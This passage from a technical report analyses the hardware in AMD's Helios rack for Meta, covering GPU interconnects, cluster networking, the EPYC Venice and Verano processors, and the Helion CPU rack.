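The standard rack has more HBM than ordinary memory, and Meta's would have less, which suits recommendation work.

The rack most likely holds 72 GPUs, since SemiAnalysis reports that Meta kept the standard number of switches. Meta could conceivably fit eight half-size GPUs in each tray, or 144 in the rack. That would restore the standard computing power and double the HBM to 20.7 TB, but Meta would lose the higher CPU-to-GPU ratio it reportedly wanted.

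### How Meta's version differed in October 2025

Meta displayed its own Helios rack, in a frame from the German manufacturer Rittal, across from AMD's at the summit. Both racks had compute trays above and below a central group of switch trays. The main differences ServeTheHome found were in the equipment at the top and bottom.

| | AMD's reference rack | Meta's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the compute trays | Power shelves | Four 64-port Ethernet switches |
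| Below the compute trays | Power shelves | More switches |
| Source of power | Inside the rack | A separate power rack beside it |
| Visible network cables | Much optical fiber | More copper |

Meta had moved the power equipment into a neighboring cabinet, called a sidecar, and used the space for switches that connect the rack to the rest of the cluster. This probably explains the change in cables. In AMD's arrangement, each GPU's network traffic leaves the rack before it reaches a switch, and that distance usually requires optical fiber. If the first switch is in the same rack, short copper cables can reach it, which avoids the expense and power use of optical transmitters and receivers.

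The sidecar makes it harder to get power into the rack. Meta's rack had connectors at the top and lower down for horizontal busbars, which carry power from the sidecar to the vertical busbar in the middle. If these bars join the vertical one directly, they must also run at about 50 V, and at a standard rack's full load the two would split the same 4,900 amperes between them.

Meta had other reasons to separate the power equipment. AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* lists a sidecar specification, Diablo 400, that Meta wrote with Google and Microsoft. It is unclear whether Meta's Helios uses that design. The industry is also preparing to distribute power at 800 V, at which delivering 245 kW takes only about 306 amperes. SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* predicts that companies will begin in late 2026 or early 2027 by adding power racks to buildings that still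 use alternating current. A company that already keeps its power equipment in a sidecar can replace that equipment without redesigning the compute rack.

Meta showed this rack four months before it announced the AMD agreement, and no public source confirms that the racks it installed by October 2026 have the same layout. Lisa Su said in February that the customization extends to the system around the GPU, which suggests that Meta's racks still differ from the reference design, but she did not say how.

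### How open the design is

Some parts of the Helios rack fit AMD's description of it as an open alternative to proprietary systems that avoids dependence on a single vendor, but the most important parts do not.

| Part | What is open | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame | The ORW specification | Any manufacturer that builds to it |
| GPU | Number formats and much of the software | AMD |
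| Host CPU | Choice of any Venice model | AMD |
| Switch trays | Ethernet and published link standards | Several system makers, with Broadcom chips |
| Cards for the network between racks | Ethernet, and standard card slots in some versions | AMD, Broadcom and possibly others |
| Software | Source code of ROCm and the switch operating system | AMD and outside developers |

HPE makes its own switch tray for Helios, but *204.8T of switching capacity per tray in the AMD Helios AI rack* (2026) reports that it uses two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips, the same as AMD's reference tray. A shortage of those chips would affect both trays. AMD relies on standard Ethernet features, so another company's chip could in principle replace the Tomahawk 6, but it would need similar capacity and a new tray.

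A competitor could design a tray for the ORW frame around its own GPU, but only AMD supplies the MI455X. Meta depends on AMD even more than other customers do, because it cannot buy its custom GPU from anyone else or easily sell it to another Helios owner.

The published specifications still let Meta get competing offers for frames, choose its own power system and network cards, and modify the software without waiting for AMD. StorageReview points out that a Helios owner can change the processor and the amount of memory, while Nvidia's Vera CPU comes in one fixed configuration.

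The openness of the rack itself distinguishes AMD less, because Nvidia also plans to contribute its Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the OCP. When AMD adopted ORW, TechRadar's *AMD embraces Meta-backed Open Rack Wide form factor* called the design's industry-wide neutrality uncertain. A good test of that neutrality will be whether companies other than AMD build GPU systems for the rack.

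The shared frame may matter most to Meta if the half-size GPU proves to be a mistake. Trays with standard MI455Xs fit the same kind of rack, so Meta could order them for later deployments without changing its frame design. It could even refit existing racks if they had enough power and cooling for the larger chips.

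## How the GPUs are connected within and between racks

The scale-up network inside a Helios rack is about six times as fast as the scale-out network between racks. The extra speed is needed, for example, when an LLM is split across the GPUs in a rack.

### One step of a model split across 72 GPUs

In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-R1 has 256 blocks of weights called experts, and it sends each token to eight of them. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) explains why operators spread the experts over many GPUs. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 cuts the number of experts per GPU from 32 to 4. That frees memory for users' conversations and lets each GPU process more tokens every time it reads an expert's weights. Nvidia measured up to 2.28 times the output per GPU when it spread a related model's experts over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of 4 or 8.

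At four experts per GPU, a Helios rack has room for all 256 experts and for second copies of the 32 busiest. Suppose each GPU serves 128 users and writes one token for each of them. In every one of the 58 layers:

1. The GPU holds each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. It sends this list to eight experts, most of them on other GPUs. At one byte per number, that is 57 KB per token.
2. The experts do their arithmetic.
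3. The eight results come back at two bytes per number, or 115 KB per token.

This comes to 172 KB per token in each layer and about 10 MB across all 58 layers. For 128 users, each GPU sends about 1.28 GB per step and receives the same amount.

| Connection | Speed per GPU in each direction | Time to send 1.28 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 26 ms |
| Two 800 Gb/s network cards | 200 GB/s | 6.4 ms |
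| Helios scale-up network | 1,800 GB/s | 0.7 ms |

To give each user 50 tokens per second, the rack has to finish each step in 20 ms. A single 400 Gb/s card would need longer than that for the exchanges alone. Two 800 Gb/s cards would need a third of the 20 ms, although GPUs can hide some of that time by processing one group of tokens while sending another. The step contains 116 exchanges in a row, so an extra 10 microseconds in each would add more than a millisecond.

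AMD's previous generation had this problem because the MI355X's fast links joined only eight GPUs, and traffic to any other GPU went through a 400 Gb/s network card. Chen, Patel and Nishball calculated in *AMD Advancing AI* (2025) that this kind of exchange ran 18 times slower on the MI355X than on Nvidia's GB200 racks, which had 900 GB/s per GPU.

### UALink over Ethernet

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) is an industry consortium's open standard for connecting AI chips. It lets one GPU read or write another GPU's memory by address, without going through ordinary network software. AMD puts these reads and writes inside Ethernet frames and calls the result UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE.

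According to StorageReview, the switches look up a fixed Ethernet address and forward the frame, as Ethernet switches have done for two decades. They don't have to process UALink itself. If a switch's buffers fill up, a standard Ethernet feature makes the sender pause, which avoids dropping data.

Chen and colleagues objected that this is "not real UALink", because AMD had renamed its own Infinity Fabric over Ethernet. They also wrote that using Ethernet was practical because the UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. Their objection to the name is fair, but the distinction makes little difference to a program running on the rack.

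Meta helped found ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking), a group that the Open Compute Project launched in October 2025 to agree on frame headers, error handling and lossless delivery. Meta (2025) announced that AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia also joined. StorageReview reports that the links in Helios run on ESUN Ethernet.

### The switches, and what 260 TB/s means

Each of the rack's twelve Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chips has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s. Every GPU has 72 lanes, six to each chip, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. All the paths are equally long, so programmers don't have to worry about which GPUs are neighbors.

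The 72 GPUs use 432 lanes on each switch chip and leave 80 idle because AMD bought a general-purpose switch, whereas Nvidia designed its NVSwitch for a 72-GPU rack and uses every lane. Shan and colleagues write that AMD had no alternative, since Broadcom is the only company selling a switch of this speed with 200 Gb/s lanes. HPE's Juniper subsidiary worked with Broadcom on HPE's switch tray, according to CRN's *HPE Backs AMD’s ‘Helios’ AI Server Rack With Bespoke Juniper Scale-Up Switch*. Celestica presented its scale-up switching work for Helios in AMD's *Accelerating the Next Era of AI* (2026), a session at the July launch event.

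AMD gives the rack 260 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth. Dividing by 72 gives about 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but the lanes add up to half of that:

- From the rack figure: 260 TB/s ÷ 72 ≈ 3.6 TB/s
- From the lanes: 72 × 200 Gb/s = 14,400 Gb/s = 1.8 TB/s

AMD therefore counts sending and receiving together, as does Nvidia. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack connects to 36 switch chips at 400 Gb/s, which also makes 14,400 Gb/s, or 1.8 TB/s, in each direction. Nvidia publishes the two-way totals of 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack. The Helios and Vera Rubin racks have equal bandwidth by this measure.

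At the July launch, AMD reported a measured 3.2 TB/s per GPU, 89% of the theoretical figure.

### What happens when a link fails

A rack has 2,592 UALoE links of two lanes each, so some of them will fail. Each GPU has three links to every switch chip, and AMD describes the loss of bandwidth at three levels:

| Failure | Share of a GPU's links lost | Bandwidth lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One link | 1 of 36 | About 3% |
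| One switch chip | 3 of 36 | About 8% |
| One switch tray | 6 of 36 | About 17% |

The GPU's copy engines, which move large blocks of data, route around the failure automatically. For data that the processing units send themselves, AMD's management software takes about a second to spread the traffic over the remaining links. The GPUs resend lost packets, and the job continues more slowly without restarting. A Vera Rubin rack spreads its switches over nine trays, so losing one tray removes about 11% of its switch capacity. AMD argues that using fewer, larger switches leaves fewer parts to fail.

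Shan and colleagues report that AMD's 200 Gb/s signals weaken too much on the copper path to the switches, so AMD has to add retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal and send out a clean copy. They estimate that about 85% of the links in Meta's racks need retimers and that each rack has more than 550 of them, all from Broadcom. These figures are consistent, since 85% of 5,184 lanes is about 4,400, or eight lanes per retimer. Nvidia's cable system works without retimers. AMD presents them as extra margin for variations in manufacturing, aging and temperature, but they also use power, and technicians have to tune them when they start up a rack.

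### From one rack to the next

Each GPU can connect to the scale-out network through up to three of AMD's Pensando "Vulcano" network cards, which run at 800 Gb/s each. Three cards carry 2,400 Gb/s, or 300 GB/s, in each direction, so a rack's 72 GPUs can send 21.6 TB/s and receive as much. AMD's figure of 43 TB/s per rack is again the total for both directions, with three cards per GPU.

Shan and colleagues expect most customers to fit two cards, which lowers the rack's bandwidth to about 29 TB/s. AMD simulated a training run on 8,000 GPUs and found that the third card made it finish about 13% sooner. The 190 GB/s that AMD measured in July is close to the most that two cards can carry in one direction, so AMD probably tested the two-card version.

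The network cards attach directly to the GPUs, and traffic between racks never passes through the host CPU. According to SemiAnalysis, this traffic does pass through the CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which adds some delay and uses some of the bandwidth of the fast link between CPU and GPU. Nvidia's arrangement is better for storage, because its GPUs can read from drives attached to the network card without involving the CPU.

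Ordinary Ethernet handles AI traffic badly because it normally assigns each stream of data to one path through the network. Web traffic consists of millions of small streams that spread out evenly, but GPUs produce a few enormous ones, and two of these can land on the same path while other paths go unused. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard from another industry consortium, addresses this, and AMD built Vulcano to support it. The card spreads the packets of one stream over all available paths. The receiving card writes each packet to the right place in GPU memory even if the packets arrive out of order, and re-requests only the missing ones. Vulcano also tracks how busy each path is and shifts traffic before queues build up.

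Vulcano can run other protocols too, including MRC, which OpenAI developed with AMD and others. MRC also scatters packets across multiple paths. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that MRC handles failures so well that engineers turned off dynamic routing in the switches. The sender now specifies each packet's route in advance. OpenAI has trained models for ChatGPT and Codex on clusters that use MRC.

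The cards also allow larger clusters. A Tomahawk 6 can serve 128 connections at 800 Gb/s or 512 at 200 Gb/s. In a two-layer network where every first-layer switch uses half its ports for GPUs, the maximum number of connections is half the square of the number of ports per switch, which is 8,192 at 800 Gb/s and 131,072 at 200 Gb/s. To reach the larger size, an operator can split each card into four slower links and build several parallel networks, called planes. With two cards, every GPU gets one link into each of eight planes. Shan and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 131,072 GPUs would need 6,144 switches and about $8,000 of scale-out equipment per GPU.

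### Meta's cluster network

Meta designs many of its own switches and the software that runs them. Since 2024 it has described a network called Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), in which the switches prevent congestion instead of the network cards. Incoming packets wait in a separate queue for each destination port, and the network schedules each queue independently (Meta, 2025). A packet enters the fabric only when its destination has room for it, and the switches then spread the data over all the paths. By October 2025, Meta had extended DSF to 18,432 accelerators, as many as 256 Helios racks hold.

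Ma and colleagues call DSF "elaborate and expensive" and say Meta "quickly pivoted away" from it. Shan and colleagues add that its scheduling needs switches with very large buffers and makes the hardware and control software much more complicated. Meta has not announced that it is dropping DSF. But in the October 2025 post that presented the larger version, Meta also introduced a second design, the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF), for its largest clusters, such as Prometheus. NSF has three layers of simpler switches with small buffers and uses adaptive routing to balance the load. A move from DSF to NSF would fit both accounts.

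Neither Meta nor AMD has said which design connects the Helios racks. The best clue comes from Shan and colleagues, who say Meta's version has six 51.2 Tb/s Minipack switches in the rack. These can't replace the twelve scale-up chips, because together they handle 307 Tb/s and the GPUs' scale-up links need 1,037 Tb/s. They are more likely the first layer of the cluster network, and they match the 64-port Ethernet switches in the rack Meta exhibited in October 2025.

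Six Minipack switches suit two Vulcano cards per GPU better than three. With two cards, the rack has 144 connections of 800 Gb/s, or 24 per switch. Another 24 of each switch's 64 ports can carry the same amount of traffic onward, leaving 16 free. With three cards, each switch would need 36 ports for GPUs, leaving only 28 for onward traffic.

The Minipack switches also suggest that the network uses NSF, because the Minipack3 has Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a chip with small buffers, while DSF needs Broadcom's Jericho chips. Another version, the Minipack3N, has an Nvidia switch chip, so Meta's AMD racks could conceivably contain Nvidia hardware.

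It is less certain whose network cards Meta uses. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Meta was not yet comfortable with AMD's previous card and had chosen Nvidia's for its MI355X clusters. A year later, an AMD article, which also appeared in Chinese as 蕃新聞's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), listed Pensando networking among the technologies the two companies were optimizing for Meta's workloads. This suggests that Meta has since accepted AMD's cards, but AMD did not name a model or say how many Meta is buying. Vulcano would work with either of Meta's networks, since it can scatter packets itself or leave that to the switches.

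### If the half-size GPU keeps all its links

Ma and colleagues assume that Meta's custom GPU keeps all 36 links, and the number of switch chips supports this. With half the links, each GPU would have 18, which do not divide evenly among twelve switch chips, so AMD would more naturally have used six.

A GPU with all the links would probably need both I/O dies, because in the MI455X the scale-up network uses all 72 lanes of one, and the host CPU and network cards connect to the other.

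| | Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | Peak FP4 | Bandwidth per petaflop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI455X | 3.6 TB/s | 40.3 petaflops | 89 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3.6 TB/s | 35 petaflops | 103 GB/s |
| Meta's custom GPU (estimate) | 3.6 TB/s | 20.1 petaflops | 179 GB/s |

For an LLM, the doubled bandwidth per petaflop would make little difference. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a GPU with half the computing power might serve 64 users instead of 128, and its exchange would take 0.36 ms instead of 0.7 ms. That would save less than 2% of a 20 ms step.

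Recommendation would benefit even less. A request in the DLRMv3 benchmark needs about 260 billion operations and 9 MB of embeddings. At its 16-bit peak, which no real program reaches, Meta's GPU could process about 9,600 requests per second. Fetching every embedding from another GPU's memory at that rate would take 87 GB/s, under 5% of the 1,800 GB/s available in each direction. Training would use the links more, because the GPUs also have to exchange weight corrections. But Meta trains many of its recommendation models on MI350Xs, which have much slower links beyond a group of eight, so the standard bandwidth would already be a big improvement.

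The unused bandwidth still costs money. Shan and colleagues estimate that the copper cabling for the scale-up network costs about $69,000 per rack. That is 1.3% of the cost of a standard rack ($5.25 million) and 2.3% of the cost of Meta's (estimated earlier at $2.94 million). Meta also needs two racks to match a standard one, and together they contain 24 Tomahawk 6 chips and about 1,100 retimers, twice as many of each as the standard rack.

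The scale-out network costs more, at $8,000 per GPU or $576,000 per rack. Adding this to the rack prices raises the network's share of the total from 10% to 16%. Meta can reduce this cost by putting the first layer of switches inside the rack. In the design Shan and colleagues priced, each GPU needs five optical modules, three of which connect the network cards to the first switch. Short copper cables could replace those three. Meta could also fit one network card per GPU instead of two, which would give the smaller GPU the same scale-out bandwidth per petaflop as an MI455X with two.

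## The EPYC Venice and Verano processors

Each compute tray in a Helios rack has one EPYC Venice processor, which controls the tray's four GPUs. Meta also runs EPYC processors in servers without GPUs, and it is preparing to use Venice in those too. Verano, the other processor named in the February agreement, will follow in the second half of 2027.

### How AMD builds Venice

Venice's cores use AMD's Zen 6 design, which comes in two versions. Standard Zen 6 cores run at up to 5 GHz, and AMD puts as many as 96 in one processor. The compact version, Zen 6c, runs more slowly but takes up less space, so AMD can fit 256 into its largest model, the EPYC 9996. Each core can run two threads at once, so that model can run 512 threads.

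Like the MI455X, Venice is built from chiplets. The EPYC 9996 has eight compute dies, each with 32 Zen 6c cores and 128 MB of shared L3 cache, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026). The version with standard cores also has eight dies, but each has 12 cores and 48 MB of cache, according to Wccftech. TSMC makes the compute dies on N2, as it does the GPU's compute dies. It makes the two I/O dies, which hold the memory controllers and external links, on N6, an older and cheaper process.

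AMD can disable some of a die's cores while keeping all of its cache. The EPYC 9176F has only 16 cores but 192 MB of cache, so it probably contains four of the 12-core dies with four active cores on each. That gives each core 12 MB of cache instead of the usual 4 MB.

The table compares the largest Venice with the largest Turin, its predecessor. The figures for Turin's dies come from AMD (2025), and those for the manufacturing processes from Wccftech.

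| | Turin (EPYC 9965) | Venice (EPYC 9996) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cores and threads | 192 and 384 | 256 and 512 |
| Compute dies | 12, with 16 cores each | 8, with 32 cores each |
| Process for the compute dies | N3E (3-nanometer) | N2 (2-nanometer) |
| I/O dies | 1 | 2 |
| L3 cache | 384 MB | 1,024 MB |
| Memory channels | 12 | 16 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 614 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| PCIe generation | 5 | 6 |
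| Rated power | 500 W | 600 W |

Memory bandwidth grows much more than core count from Turin to Venice. A memory channel is a separate connection between the processor and its memory modules, and it moves 8 bytes per transfer. With ordinary DDR5 modules at 8 billion transfers per second, Venice's 16 channels carry 1,024 GB/s. Reaching 1,638 GB/s requires MRDIMMs, which read two sets of memory chips at once and interleave their data, raising the rate to 12.8 billion transfers per second. With MRDIMMs, the largest Venice has 6.4 GB/s per core, twice as much as the largest Turin.

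Venice is the first server CPU with the sixth generation of PCIe, the standard link between devices inside a server. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists 128 PCIe lanes per processor, while xpu.pub lists 96. Either is enough for a Helios tray if each of the four GPUs uses 16 lanes. Sixteen lanes carry 128 GB/s in each direction, and the total of 256 GB/s matches AMD's figure for the link between an MI455X and its host. In Helios, the CPU and GPUs share one memory address space through AMD's Infinity Fabric.

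The large models fit a new socket, SP7, which measures 123.6 by 100.6 mm. That is about 12% larger than Turin's socket, according to Wccftech's *AMD Goes Bigger With EPYC Venice and Verano*. A smaller socket, SP8, will take models with 8 to 128 cores and half as many memory channels. AMD plans to ship those models in the first half of 2027.

### How much faster it is than Turin

AMD tested both processors in July 2026. The gains below come from the results in Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*.

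| Test | Gain of the EPYC 9996 over the EPYC 9965 |
| --- | --- |
| Serving web pages (NGINX) | 18% |
| Replaying the work of five AI agents | 50% |
| Searching for similar items (FAISS) | 59% |
| Data processing and machine learning (TPCx-AI) | 73% |

Venice has 33% more cores. Its gain in serving web pages is smaller than that, but its gains in the data-heavy tests are much larger. The FAISS result is the most relevant to Meta, which wrote and open-sourced that library. A recommendation system does a similar search when it picks candidate posts. Venice also draws up to 20% more power, which reduces the FAISS gain to about 33% per watt.

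All of these are AMD's own measurements. Meta will care more about the results in its own labs, which neither company has published.

### The host CPU in a Helios tray

The EPYC 9G76 is a version of Venice that AMD made for Helios. It has 96 standard Zen 6 cores, runs at up to 4.8 GHz and draws up to 500 W. Fast cores matter because a single thread often has to prepare the next instructions for a GPU, and extra cores can't speed up that thread.

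The 18 host CPUs in a rack draw at most 9 kW, less than 4% of the rack's 245 kW. Replacing them with 256-core models would raise the CPUs' maximum draw to 10.8 kW and add 2,880 cores per rack. But the 256-core model is slower, with a guaranteed speed under load of 2.55 GHz, compared with 3.4 GHz for the 9G76. Neither AMD nor Meta has named the model in Meta's racks.

Venice has enough memory bandwidth to supply all four GPUs in a tray. If each GPU reads from the CPU's memory at 128 GB/s, together they need 512 GB/s, half of what Venice delivers with ordinary DDR5. The same traffic would use 83% of Turin's memory bandwidth and leave little for the CPU's own work.

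AMD says GPUs produce up to 1.8 times as many tokens per second with a Venice host as with a Turin host. StorageReview traces this figure to a test in which the GPU had to fetch the weights of a 30-billion-parameter LLM from the CPU's memory. The PCIe link was running at 89% to 95% of its limit, so a link twice as fast nearly doubled the projected speed. An LLM whose weights are already in the GPU's memory would gain far less. Recommendation servers copy embeddings from the CPU's memory for each request, but in the DLRMv3 benchmark this comes to only about 9 MB, which takes less than 0.1 ms at 128 GB/s. For Meta, the faster link would therefore matter mostly when a server batches many requests.

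### Ordinary servers

Most of Meta's EPYC processors do other work for its core services. In a data center, such work includes running web servers, databases, caches and storage, and preparing the data that GPUs train on.

Some features of Venice suit this work. One, called FAST, keeps some cores at a high clock speed while the others run more slowly. A server could answer users' requests on the fast cores and process the day's logs on the rest. Venice can also run small language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without a GPU. Meta already serves some of its recommendation models on CPUs, so it could use this capability too.

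Meta may get a version of Venice that other customers don't. In its July article on the partnership, AMD wrote that it expects Venice to offer "customization in areas especially important to Meta's workloads", but did not explain what this means. A special model could have its own combination of core count, clock speed and power, as the 9G76 does, without new silicon.

### What the CPU does during an agent's task

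In its July description of the EPYC 9006 series, AMD divides CPU work in AI data centers into host nodes, general-purpose servers and what it calls the agent sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without access to anyone else's data.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a birthday present under $50 that will arrive by Friday. The work could go like this:

1. A CPU receives the message, loads the earlier conversation and converts the text into tokens.
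2. The GPU reads the tokens and writes a request to search three shops.
3. The CPU sends the searches, waits for the shops' websites to reply and reduces the pages to plain text.
4. The GPU reads the text and writes a short program to compare prices and delivery dates.
5. The CPU starts a sandbox, runs the program and collects the result.
6. The GPU writes the answer, and the CPU turns it back into text, saves the conversation and sends the reply.

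During steps 3 and 5, the GPU has nothing to do for this person. It can serve other people, so its arithmetic units may stay busy, but it still has to store the intermediate results of the conversation. With Llama 3.1 405B, these take up about 8.3 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. If the shops take five seconds to reply, other users can't use that memory during that time.

The server can instead move the 8.3 GB to the CPU's memory, which takes about 65 ms over one 128 GB/s link, and bring it back when the search is done. Slow CPU work therefore also occupies GPU memory or adds traffic between the two chips. This would be a bigger concern for Meta's 144 GB GPUs than for standard MI455Xs.

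It is hard to say how many CPUs a company needs to run AI agents. AMD counts one agent per thread, but an agent waiting for a website needs almost no computing power, while one compiling a large program can keep many cores busy. In *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026), Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su says the industry expects the ratio of accelerators to CPUs to fall from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually 1:1. Helios is already at 4:1. Kanishka Chauhan of Gartner is more cautious, noting that CPUs already handle much of the work around AI models.

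### Venice at Meta so far

In February, AMD announced that Meta would be a lead customer for Venice. By July, Meta was validating Venice servers in its labs, and engineers were preparing to deploy them at scale. AMD described the early lab results as promising. Kovar reports that AMD began shipping Venice for revenue in the third quarter.

The Helios racks that Meta had online by early November almost certainly contain the first Venice processors it is using outside its test servers. A few racks would hold only a few dozen of these processors.

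Meta's progress with ordinary Venice servers is less clear. On the November earnings call, Su said that cloud providers were deploying Venice that quarter and would start renting it to customers in early 2027. She mentioned Meta in connection with Helios. Limited supply may slow Meta down. StorageReview wrote in July that demand for AMD's best server CPUs exceeded supply and that buyers were waiting longer.

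### What Verano is

Verano is the EPYC 9006 LP, a low-power member of the series that also includes Venice. The February press release called it "a next-generation EPYC processor", which made it sound like Venice's successor. But Su placed both in the Zen 6 family on the call that day, and AMD's product names have since confirmed her description.

AMD designed Verano mainly as a host CPU for racks of GPUs. The table compares it with Nvidia's Vera and the Venice model in Helios. Vera's figures come from NAND Research.

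| | Venice (EPYC 9G76) | Verano | Nvidia Vera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cores | 96 | Up to 72 | 88 |
| Peak clock speed | 4.8 GHz | Up to 5 GHz | Not listed |
| Type of memory | DDR5 | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 1.6 TB/s | Not published | 1.2 TB/s |
| Rated power | 500 W | Not published | 250 to 450 W |

Verano differs from Venice mainly in its memory. Manufacturers usually solder LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones, to the circuit board, so one failed chip can make the whole board useless. Verano instead uses replaceable LPDDR5X modules called SOCAMM2. They lie flat on the board, which improves airflow and allows simpler cooling plates, according to Overclock3D's *AMD confirms SOCAMM2 memory support for 2027 EPYC “Verano” CPUs*. Micron already makes 256 GB SOCAMM2 modules, and Verano has 24 memory channels.

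Verano also has a faster link to GPUs. It uses xGMI, AMD's own connection between processors, at 112 billion transfers per second per lane, compared with 64 billion for Venice's PCIe. If each GPU still gets 16 lanes, its link would carry about 448 GB/s in both directions combined, up from 256 GB/s. That would narrow the gap with Nvidia, whose link between Vera and Rubin averages 900 GB/s per GPU.

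AMD plans to ship Verano in the second half of 2027. In its July press release, the company names Verano as the host CPU of Helios 500, the next version of the rack (AMD, 2026). Verano is therefore not part of Meta's first gigawatt as AMD described it. Schroth (2026) reports in *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores* that Su displayed an EPYC processor with LPDDR memory at the Open Compute Project summit in October 2026. It was presumably Verano, the only processor in the series with that memory.

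As xpu.pub notes, AMD has not said whether Verano combines Venice's compute dies with a new I/O die or is a single piece of silicon. Six of Venice's 12-core dies would give exactly 72 cores, which makes the combination more likely. Reports disagree about the socket. Tom's Hardware and Wccftech say Verano uses SP8, but xpu.pub says it has its own package. The separate package seems more plausible, because AMD designed SP8 for eight channels of DDR5.

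AMD also has not explained the "workload-specific optimizations" it worked on with Meta. One clue is AMD's statement, reported by StorageReview, that select customers will also use Verano as a general-purpose processor where performance per watt matters most. Meta would fit that description, since the power available to its data centers limits how many servers it can run. If Meta is one of those customers, it wants Verano for more than hosting GPUs, and many of the chips could end up in ordinary servers.

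### Helion, a rack of CPUs

On October 12, 2026, AMD introduced Helion, a rack design for running AI agents. Unlike the similarly named Helios racks, the largest version of Helion contains no GPUs. According to *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026), AMD developed that version for operators of very large data centers, who can connect it to separate racks of GPUs. Another version, for ordinary companies, combines CPUs with up to 16 of AMD's smaller MI350P GPUs.

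The maximum number of cores per rack rose within a month of the launch. In October, AMD gave a limit of 32,768 cores, or 128 processors with 256 cores each. On the November earnings call, Su said a rack holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads. That makes 36,864 cores, more than 20 times as many as in a standard Helios rack.

The fullest racks seem to depend on the more efficient 400 W version of AMD's 256-core processor, which has as many cores as the 600 W version but can't run them as fast. EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) gives power ratings of about 120 kW for the liquid-cooled racks and 60 kW for the air-cooled ones. In July, AMD estimated the power use of a rack full of the 400 W processors, and its figures work out to roughly 815 W per processor once memory, networking and everything else are included. At that rate,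 144 processors would need about 117 kW, just under the liquid-cooled limit. With the 600 W version, the processors alone would use 86 kW, and the whole rack would probably exceed 120 kW.

Helion uses a narrower frame than Helios. The frame follows the Open Compute Project's 21-inch Open Rack standard, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* gives the version as 4, while ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) gives it as 3.

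AMD did not name Meta as a buyer when it introduced Helion. The companies that published statements of support included Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo, which sell servers or networking equipment. Meta is still an obvious potential customer because it runs its own data centers and offers an agent to millions of people, but it also designs its own servers and could put Venice in those without buying a Helion rack.

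Analysts told Thomas that moving agents' work from the GPU servers to separate CPU racks could keep the GPUs busier, but that the added network traffic might complicate deployment and reduce the savings. In the shopping example, the task switches between CPU and GPU six times. The messages are mostly short text, so the delay would be tiny compared with waiting for a website. The network would carry much more data if the server also moved the 8.3 GB of intermediate results to another rack.

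### The case for Arm

AMD's EPYC processors use x86, the instruction set that Intel developed. Most phones use a different one, from the British company Arm, and Arm-based server processors have become serious competitors to x86 ones. Software compiled for one instruction set doesn't run directly on the other, so its owner has to recompile it.

Meta already has both x86 and Arm processors, since the Grace CPUs it buys from Nvidia, for servers with and without GPUs, are Arm. Meta writes much of its own software, so x86 compatibility matters less to it than to a company that depends on old commercial programs.

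On the February call, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked Su about a competitor's push to sell standalone Arm CPUs. He didn't name the company, but the description fits Nvidia. Su avoided a direct comparison and said that demand for CPUs was "absolutely on fire", that Venice and Verano would cover more of her largest customers' workloads, and that AI needs all types of computing.

Nvidia argues that agents need fast individual threads. An agent often can't begin one step until the previous one has finished, and adding cores doesn't shorten that wait. In July, AMD responded mainly by emphasizing core count. It estimates that a server with two 256-core Venice processors would score 2,070 on the SPECrate 2026 benchmark, and it gives a score of 925 for a server with two Vera processors.

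Those scores also support part of Nvidia's argument. Dividing them by the number of cores gives 4.0 for Venice and 5.3 for Vera, so a Vera core does about 30% more work than one of Venice's compact cores. AMD's faster 96-core model beats Vera by about 20% per core, which works out to a score of around 1,210 for two processors, 31% more than Vera's. But AMD ran each of those processors at 600 W, 33% more than Vera's maximum, so the two models are about equal per watt. Venice has a clear lead when many tasks run at once and a much smaller one when each task needs a fast core.

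AMD's claims about agents are weaker. It says Venice can run 2.8 times as many agents per watt as the Arm AGI, a 136-core processor from Arm itself. This comes entirely from counting threads:

- Venice: 512 threads ÷ 400 W = 1.28 per watt
- Arm AGI: 136 threads ÷ 300 W = 0.45 per watt

The Arm AGI chip runs one thread per core and Venice runs two, but two threads sharing a core don't do twice the work. AMD's own SPECrate 2017 estimates are 4,900 for the 600 W Venice and 1,944 for the Arm chip, which would give Venice 26% more performance per watt.

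OpenAI chose Turin as the host CPU for its first custom AI chips, which is some outside evidence in AMD's favor. xpu.pub expects a closer contest in 2027, when Verano will compete with Vera and both will use the same type of memory. The February agreement already specifies Venice for Meta's first gigawatt. Meta's ordinary servers are more open to competition, because Meta can compare x86 and Arm on its own software each time it orders more.

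## How much hardware a gigawatt is, and how much has been delivered

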